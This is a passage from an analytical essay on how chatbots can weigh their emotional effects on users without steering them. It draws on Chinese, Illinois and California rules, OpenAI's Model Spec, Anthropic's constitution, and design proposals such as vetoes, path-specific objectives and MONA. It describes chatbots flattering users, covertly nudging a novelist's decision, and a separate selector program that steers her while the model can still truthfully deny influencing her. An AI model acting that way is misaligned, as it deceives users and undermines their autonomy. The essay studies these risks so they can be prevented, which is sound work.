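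The regulators' first draft, published in December 2025, explicitly required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the product, so long as this protected their privacy (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). If providers found "extreme emotions or addiction", they had to intervene. They also had to remind users that they were talking to an AI, prompt them to take breaks, and let users of emotional companionship services leave without obstruction.

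The final rules kept the basic duty. Xinhua reports that platforms must now detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use. The law firm Latham & Watkins says providers must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial regulator before launching it, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

The same regulators worry about companies steering people. The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, identify "anthropomorphic inducement" as the core risk the final rules address, meaning that a machine's human-like manner may draw people in. The draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), would have banned algorithmic manipulation and "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions. It would also have barred companies from designing a service to control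 users' psychology or replace their social lives. Under the draft clause on decisions, as under the European ban, whether an influence is prohibited depends largely on its result. If waiting is a reasonable choice for the novelist, a covert push toward it might not have violated that clause.

A provider can meet a duty to detect distress and intervene without choosing replies by their predicted effect. It can respond to signs of distress with a fixed measure, such as a crisis line number or a reminder to take a break. But a company that had to show regulators that its interventions worked would have a reason to start comparing replies by how much they calmed people. Such a company would be an obvious customer for something like EmoGuard, which reviews the user's messages and then advises a chatbot character.

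董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, object that the final rules identify vulnerable groups by a single kind of criterion, and propose adding a person's mental condition. This would direct protection toward people with a mental illness, whom age limits miss. Someone would also have to identify these people, and some of the models that Aquilina and colleagues tested often got this wrong.

### Illinois and California

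Illinois took almost the opposite approach in its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, so a company can't offer the public an AI therapist. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

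An Illinois therapist therefore couldn't use a tool like the emotion tracker in PsychēChat, even privately, to notice how a client's feelings shifted during a session. That rule applies to licensed professionals, and an ordinary chatbot company may detect distress in its users. This seems backward in one respect, because the therapist is best able to notice the tool's mistakes.

The law may still affect wellbeing layers. It defines therapy as services that diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioral health. A company that advertised its layer as improving users' mental health could be offering therapy without a license, while one that promised "more helpful conversations" might not be, even if the software were identical. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, but it is doubtful that this exemption covers a system that adapts each reply to one person.

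When the Illinois law requires a client's consent, for example before AI assists with a recorded session, the consent must be specific, informed, written and revocable. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count. Users' agreement to Facebook's data policy, which the company cited as consent after its emotion experiment, would not meet this standard.

California's law, SB 243, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People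 harmed by a violation can sue.

Most of these duties require a fixed response to what a user has written, like the crisis-line rule discussed at the beginning. From July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report on their crisis referrals, and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking. None of these duties requires operators to predict which reply would do the most good.

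SB 243 also does little about companies that steer users for profit. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that provision. A companion therefore doesn't violate SB 243 merely by keeping an adult talking, even if it answers "goodbye" by hinting at a secret, the most effective tactic in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. Other consumer protection laws might still apply. The Chinese draft, by contrast, required emotional companions to stop when the user asked.

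### A right not to be manipulated

Cass Sunstein, whose choice engines would steer people openly, wants the law to do more against hidden steering. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, he defines manipulation roughly as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, and argues for a right not to be manipulated. He would start by banning particular practices. The clearest targets, which he compares to theft, are those that take people's money or time without their real agreement, such as hidden fees or subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel.

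Sunstein accepts that his definition is approximate. A general ban based on it would be vague and would cover too much ordinary behavior, including some advertising and courtship. But lawmakers don't need to settle every borderline case before they act against plainly manipulative practices, just as they can prohibit fraud without prohibiting all lies. His approach would also cover small losses that no court would call significant harm, such as an unwanted charge of a few dollars to each of a million people.

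The novelist would gain little from it at first. D takes nothing from her that resembles stolen money, and B would look like theft only if, say, the company was flattering her to sell a subscription. A list of prohibited practices also works best against tactics people have already recognized. A system that searches among replies for whatever works can find a tactic nobody has thought to list, and may use a different one on each user.

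### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. It released the current version on October 29, 2026, and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The document is built around five values: being faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

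OpenAI wants its models to avoid two opposite mistakes, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that only follows instructions literally or "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people when they most need its abilities. But a model that privately decides what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

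The passage does allow predictions. GPT should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. For example, it can tell someone about to send an angry email that she might regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

This allows GPT to use a forecast to help decide what to raise with the user, but not to make her choice for her. If GPT predicted that the novelist would later be glad she had waited, it could tell her so and ask about her savings. It could not send D and quietly try to get her to wait. It also could not send B, because GPT should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

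The Spec also comes close to requiring disclosure. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization. If they ask how GPT used their past conversations or other context, it should answer fully and accurately. The novelist could therefore ask whether the chatbot softened its opinion because she once mentioned being anxious. But she would have to ask, and a general score for predicted wellbeing might not count as context about her.

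The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which discouraged behavior that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. A reward for closeness, like the goal in *RLVER*'s training prompt, would be hard to reconcile with that section.

Many of the rules are defaults. Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override user-level principles, so the novelist could probably ask for only encouragement while she finished a draft. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. A harder example would be a user who has a foolish but not dangerous plan and has asked GPT not to question it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

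### Anthropic's disclosure test

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its model Claude to have. Its honesty rules exclude white lies and false impressions created through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude may choose what to emphasize and put things kindly, as long as it doesn't mislead. It should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". This is close to the distinction between C, which changes how the novelist hears the assessment, and B, which changes what she learns.

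Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

Applying the test to the novelist's chatbot would mean imagining that each reply included a sentence explaining its purpose. C would work almost as well if it added "I put the strengths first so that the criticism would be easier to take". Adding "I left out the weaknesses to cheer you up" would defeat the purpose of B. D would have to add "I am asking these questions because I want you to postpone, and I am holding back my opinion". A chatbot willing to write that could include it in the reply, which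 would bring D much closer to ordinary advice.

The test is easy to apply but has gaps. Like the accounts that define manipulation by secrecy, it does little to rule out open pressure. A chatbot could be comfortable admitting that it planned to ask the novelist about her resignation every evening until she gave up. Because the test depends on what the model is comfortable with, a model convinced that it was acting for her good might allow itself too much. The test also doesn't require Claude to disclose anything, so she may never get the chance to object.

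Anthropic wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives. Claude should not flatter, or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake, though reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and generally to favor autonomy over welfare when a legal activity endangers only the person who chooses it. By that standard, whether the novelist resigns is clearly her decision.

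### Where the rules and the safeguards conflict

Both companies want their models to care about users' wellbeing without managing them. They take much the same approach, which is to have the model raise its concerns openly and leave the decision to the user. This works for the novelist but helps less in a crisis, when a company may want to act whether or not the user agrees.

In 2025, OpenAI's routing of sensitive ChatGPT messages overrode users' choice of model, often without their noticing. If a model treated a user's stated choice this way in conversation, that would be hard to reconcile with what the current Model Spec says about agency. But the Spec governs how models behave, and a router is a separate component that decides which model answers. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI called the Spec "just one component of our overall safety strategy". The company can justify routing as a way to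 prevent serious harm, but that justification is weaker when a message is merely emotional.

Anthropic's rules go somewhat further. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority, so any other training or instruction given to Claude should be consistent with it. An instruction from a wellbeing layer like EmoGuard to talk the novelist out of resigning without revealing the aim would conflict with the disclosure test. A reward for raising users' moods would also conflict with the constitution if it led Claude to flatter them.

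A layer could still steer her without giving Claude any instruction. Suppose Claude drafted replies A and C, both honest, and a third that asked a few sincere questions before giving an opinion. A separate program could then send whichever draft it predicted would delay her longest. If she asked Claude whether it was trying to influence her decision, Claude could truthfully say no, because the other program had chosen which draft to send.

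## How could a system heed its effects without steering the user?

A developer could let the chatbot forecast how its replies will affect the user but limit which decisions those forecasts may influence. Forbidding all forecasts would rule out steering, but the chatbot would then have no reason to prefer reply C, which gives the novelist the full assessment with the strengths first, to the harsher reply A. It would also have no way to avoid a reply that was likely to push someone in crisis toward self-harm.

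Several designs let a system heed its effects without steering the user, and the four possible replies to the novelist show how these designs differ. The system's forecasts of her mood right after reading are the same as before: 35 for A, 80 for B (which mentions only strengths), 55 for C and 65 for D (which asks questions designed to make her postpone resigning).

### A floor under the forecast

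Suppose the system discards every reply with a forecast mood below 40 and ranks the others by how well they answer her question:

$$\text{reply}^{*}=\arg\max_{y\in Y,\; m(y)\ge 40} q(y)$$

Here $m(y)$ is her forecast mood after reply $y$, and $q(y)$ is how well $y$ answers her. The floor removes A. Of the three replies left, only C gives the full assessment, so the system sends C.

The forecast now works as a veto. Raising B's forecast from 80 to 100 wouldn't help B, because B already clears the floor. Forecasting errors also do less harm, because the system may let an overrated reply through but gives it no advantage over the others that pass.

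But a veto can hide bad news. If the developer sets the floor at 60, the veto also removes C, leaving only B and D. B at least answers part of her question, so the chatbot would send her flattery because of a rule meant to protect her. The developer could reply that the floor should screen out dangerous replies, not disappointing ones. If the floor removes every full answer, the chatbot can also say that it has some criticism and ask whether she wants to hear it now. But someone still has to choose the number, and a cautious company will be tempted to set it high.

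*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) uses a veto of this kind to prevent unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. The system chooses among five types of reply, from encouraging companionship to directing the user toward other people. It tracks how attached the user seems, on a scale that ends with the chatbot displacing her human relationships. In the main test, it allowed a type of reply only if some plan beginning with that type kept the risk of reaching that point within 5 percent over the next eight turns. The plan had to meet this limit under each of three models of how she might react. Among the permitted types, the system picked the one that left open the most ways to continue safely and usefully.

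In simulated 30-turn conversations, 99.8 percent of users reached the harmful stage when the chatbot always chose the most "helpful" type of reply. With the veto, 2.7 percent did, and average helpfulness fell from 1.00 to 0.67. A simple filter that looked one turn ahead did equally well. When directing users toward other people had a weaker effect, planning further ahead mattered more. A one-turn filter that remembered the conversation then let 17.8 percent of users reach the harmful stage, compared with 2.7 percent for the planner, at almost the same helpfulness.

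The helpfulness scores need careful reading because Picano and Niyato assigned them to types of reply in advance. Encouraging companionship scores 1.00 and challenging the user's claims scores 0.45, so honest criticism of a chapter would probably score poorly. Always choosing the safest plan caused no harm in the simulation, but it scored only about 0.25 for helpfulness, the score for sending the user to other people every time. The simulated users' reactions were based partly on statistics from real conversations and partly on assumptions, and Picano and Niyato say the system still needs validation on data that follow real users over time.

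### Content before wording

A developer could also reverse the order. The system would first keep only the replies that contain what the novelist needs to know, which are A and C, and then use the forecasts to choose between them. It would send C, which has the better forecasts.

The veto and the content-first system agree here, but they would disagree if the chapter were so weak that even the gentlest full assessment had a forecast mood of 30. A veto with a floor of 40 would block that assessment, while the content-first system would send it.

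Someone has to decide what the user needs to know, and if the developer decides, that could bring back the paternalism the design is supposed to prevent. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what it thinks of a chapter from her first novel and mentions that she is about to resign from her job. The chapter's weaknesses are relevant, but she may already know what first novels earn and not want a lecture about it. One safeguard is to have a component that sees her message, but not the forecasts of her reaction, list the points a reply must cover. The system then can't drop a point because it would upset her. The chatbot could also show her the list, so that she can remove the income figures or ask for something it missed.

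Wording can mislead too, as it did when Ms. Jackson's doctor told her how many patients die instead of how many survive. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* notes that an assistant can be supportive and still criticize, which is what C tries to do. But *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) warns that an empathic and authoritative tone may make people trust unverified advice too much. The risk also grows with the number of drafts. Among a hundred versions of the same assessment, the one that leaves the user happiest may also be the one most likely to make her overlook the weaknesses it describes. The system could guard against this by checking that a test reader can name those weaknesses after reading the draft.

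None of the systems that Qiu, Xia or the Tencent team built works in this order, so the design is still only a proposal.

### No credit for changing the user

The veto and the content-first design leave the system's goal alone and restrict its choices. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose changing what the system gets credit for. A reply can raise a chatbot's score in two ways:

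$$\text{reply}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{quality of the answer}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{score}$$

$$\text{reply}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{user's mood}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{score}$$

A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects a reply has through approved causal paths. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to manipulate deliberately, and they give people's political beliefs as one example. If mood is delicate, the system scores each reply as if the user's mood had changed the way it would have after a default reply.

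Suppose a company scores each reply by adding the quality of the answer to twice the user's mood, perhaps because happy users give better ratings. The answer scores below are invented. The default reply is a bare acknowledgment, which would leave the user's mood at 50.

| Reply | Answer | Mood | Ordinary score | Score with mood held at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 35 | 150 | 180 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 200 | 140 |
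| C | 80 | 55 | 190 | 180 |
| D | 20 | 65 | 150 | 120 |

B ranks highest on the ordinary score. With mood held at 50, B loses its advantage and A and C tie. This removes the reward for flattering her, but also the reward for being kind, because C's gentler order improves the score only through her mood.

A system trained with the delicate state held fixed can still respond when that state changes. In a small test, Farquhar and colleagues had a simulated agent fetch an ice cream. The long way earned 1 point and the short way 10, but a person was blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushed the person into the river and took the short way. The path-specific agent went the long way, because its training scored the short way as if the person were still there. If the person ended up in the river by accident, though, it took the short way. Similarly, a chatbot could respond to a novelist's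 loss of ambition without gaining anything by causing it.

#### What the designer has to model

To apply this to a chatbot, a developer needs a causal diagram that separates the user's mood, beliefs and wishes, which are hard to tell apart. The developer also has to observe the delicate state at least roughly and estimate how it would have developed without the reply. For that estimate, Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a default system that people trust, using a rule of thumb about how the state usually changes, or holding it fixed. Experiments alone can't establish the quantities the method needs, except for effects one step ahead, so the estimates depend on a simulation or on further assumptions.

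Freezing the state is the easiest option, but it can lock in what the user would have outgrown, as can serving the user's initial preferences. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because the client endorsed them at the start.

Deciding what counts as delicate is also a moral choice, and protecting too much makes a chatbot useless. If the novelist's beliefs counted as delicate, the chatbot would get no credit for telling her anything. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows the problem in two simple games. In one, a player who is usually strong but sometimes weak can bluff to avoid an attack. In the other, a player knows a number and earns points mainly by helping a partner guess it, but can occasionally gain more by misleading the partner. The paper compares a path-specific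 objective with a *shield*, which rejects any strategy a checking program finds deceptive.

Both methods stopped the bluffing. In the guessing game, the shielded player learned to report the number honestly, while the path-specific player learned nothing, because its only way to score was to influence its partner. For a chatbot that gives advice, this favors vetoing deception over removing all reward for influence. But the shield had to check every possible situation and start from a strategy known to be safe, which was easy in these games but would be hard in open conversation.

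#### Why the effect remains

A system without an incentive to change people may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, path-specific training, on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' tastes, without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

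The method therefore protects people only if they are *stable*, meaning that influence nobody intends is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut under random fumbling. A confident novelist reading a blunt assessment may be stable, but someone in crisis may not be, and the developer would still need a veto for that person.

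In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive from hiding it. A designer can remove it by, for example, keeping the system from affecting people. Path-specific training hides it, because the system learns as if its replies had no effect on the part of the user deemed delicate. This training doesn't change the company's own incentive. If happier users bring in more money, the company has a reason to classify mood as not delicate.

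*MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, takes a related approach. It trains a system on the immediate result of each step plus an overseer's approval, so the system has no incentive to control what happens at later steps. A chatbot trained this way would gain nothing by winning the novelist's trust to influence her next month. But it would still have an incentive to control the immediate result, so if that result is her mood, it would still send B.

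### What she would choose on reflection

These designs protect the user from particular kinds of influence, whatever she would think of the outcome. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, instead uses the user's own considered view as the standard. A person is in "semi-ideal" conditions for a decision if she has received all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think, given the difficulty of the decision. A statement is *manipulative* if it tends to move her choice further from the one she would endorse in those conditions, and *deceptive* if it tends to move her beliefs further from the ones she would endorse in them.

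The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney doesn't assume that the user reasons well or draws the right conclusions. He wants a test that doesn't depend on officials or developers deciding what is rational or good for her. He rejects AI paternalism for now because allowing it would in effect mean training systems to promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators.

A system can use the test to choose replies. Suppose the novelist thinks her book has a 50 percent chance of finding a publisher, but would say 20 percent with full information and time. She would say 10 percent after reading A, 25 after C, 45 after D and 70 after B. B is deceptive because it moves her further from 20 percent than she started. C brings her closest, so a system that minimized the distance would send C. If C's praise had left her at 40 percent, the system would have sent A instead. Her mood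 score doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

The test is less clear about her resignation. If she would endorse waiting, D moves her toward that choice, so it isn't manipulative even if it works by unsettling her. If she would endorse resigning, D is manipulative even if its questions are sensible. Tarsney accepts that his test depends on where people end up, not how they got there. Renzo, who objects to getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason, would find this too permissive.

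A chatbot can't put the novelist in semi-ideal conditions before answering, so it has to predict what she would endorse, and a bad prediction could present the developer's opinion as hers. Tarsney answers that researchers can check such predictions by giving real people the information and time and seeing what they conclude. He admits that doing this directly for every model is unrealistic, since evaluating even one would take thousands of hours of work.

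Current models also aren't very good at the easier task of predicting how a conversation will change someone's mind. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) found correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 between predicted and actual changes in belief, and the models systematically misjudged the size of the changes. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 percent of the variation between people. Predicting what the novelist would think after a month of research is probably harder, especially if a year of full-time writing would be a transformative experience for her.

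Tarsney also limits the information to what is available to humanity as a whole, such as material on the public internet. That includes what first-time novelists earn but not the faults of an unpublished chapter. To cover those faults, a developer would have to extend the test to include, say, the opinions of several experienced readers.

Because direct testing takes so many resources, Tarsney proposes *defensive systems*, separate AI systems that look for misleading statements and add context. A defensive system might leave B unchanged but add a note that B mentions no weaknesses, which would bring it closer to C. He cites research in which language models found flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead, but the wider proposal is untested. He also wants AI-generated text to carry a record of the model, the prompt and the unedited output. This record wouldn't be enough to show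 that a reply was chosen for its predicted effect, because the reader still wouldn't see the rejected drafts.

### Asking her

The chatbot could avoid much of this guesswork by asking, "Do you want a frank opinion or encouragement?" If the novelist says "frank", it can send A or C. If she says "encouragement", it can send B, and she will know that B isn't a full assessment. D fits neither answer, but she might ask for it if the chatbot offered to help her think through the decision.

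She could also set the goal herself, using a visible slider that divides the weight between the quality of the answer and her mood. With the scores in the table above, the system would choose C until mood carried about 62 percent of the weight, and B above that. No setting of the earlier blend of mood and six-month wellbeing selected C, because neither measure included whether the reply answered her question. A slider is useful only if the company lets users adjust the weight of the things they care about.

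Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system should also show people what it has inferred about their preferences. If someone watches a few musicals from the 1970s, a recommender could ask whether she really likes them or this was an exception. A chatbot that concluded that the novelist couldn't bear criticism could tell her so and let her correct that conclusion.

### If people choose flattery

People given a choice may choose flattery, as most participants did when Ibrahim and colleagues let them try three versions of a chatbot. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that people often name truthfulness among the things they want from AI, but they may prefer something else when they use it.

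People seem to want only so much flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering version and found that people didn't want more flattery than the ordinary one gave them. Companies may already have adjusted their models to the level users like, so this isn't evidence that people want less. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, those who chose the challenging version were more likely than those who chose the flattering one to say that it gave the most objective advice. Some people evidently choose knowing what they are giving up.

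Choosing "encouragement" from a labeled menu also differs from preferring a flattering reply that looks like an honest one. The novelist who picks encouragement may be choosing poorly, but the chatbot hasn't deceived her, and she can still ask someone else about her chapter's weaknesses. If the developer thinks she is making a mistake, the chatbot can tell her that a frank opinion would be more useful before Monday.

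Choice also seems to affect how much people value the support they get. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a person's. This suggests that one style of reply won't suit everyone, although participants chose between partners, not between frank and encouraging replies.

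However, talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, whether or not they had wanted it the first time. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted people's preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. A user's answer to the chatbot's question may therefore reflect what earlier chatbots got her used to. Asking again from time to time, with neither answer preselected, would let her reconsider but wouldn't undo that influence.

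### Using the designs together

| Design | Reply to the novelist | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | C, with a floor of 40 | Simulated conversations and simple games |
| Content first | C | None; a proposal |
| Path-specific objective | A or C | Simple games and a simulated recommender |
| Semi-ideal test | C, or A if C's praise misleads her | None as a way of choosing replies |
| Asking | Whichever kind she requests | Experiments on people's choice of chatbot or partner |

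A developer can combine these designs, but the order matters. Suppose the novelist asks for a frank opinion. If the veto runs first with a floor of 60, it removes A and C, and the content check then rejects B and D. A badly designed system would fall back on whichever of B and D has the better forecast. If the content check runs first, it identifies A and C as honest, and the system can then detect that the floor blocks both. It can draft a gentler version, or tell her that it has criticism and let her decide when to read it.
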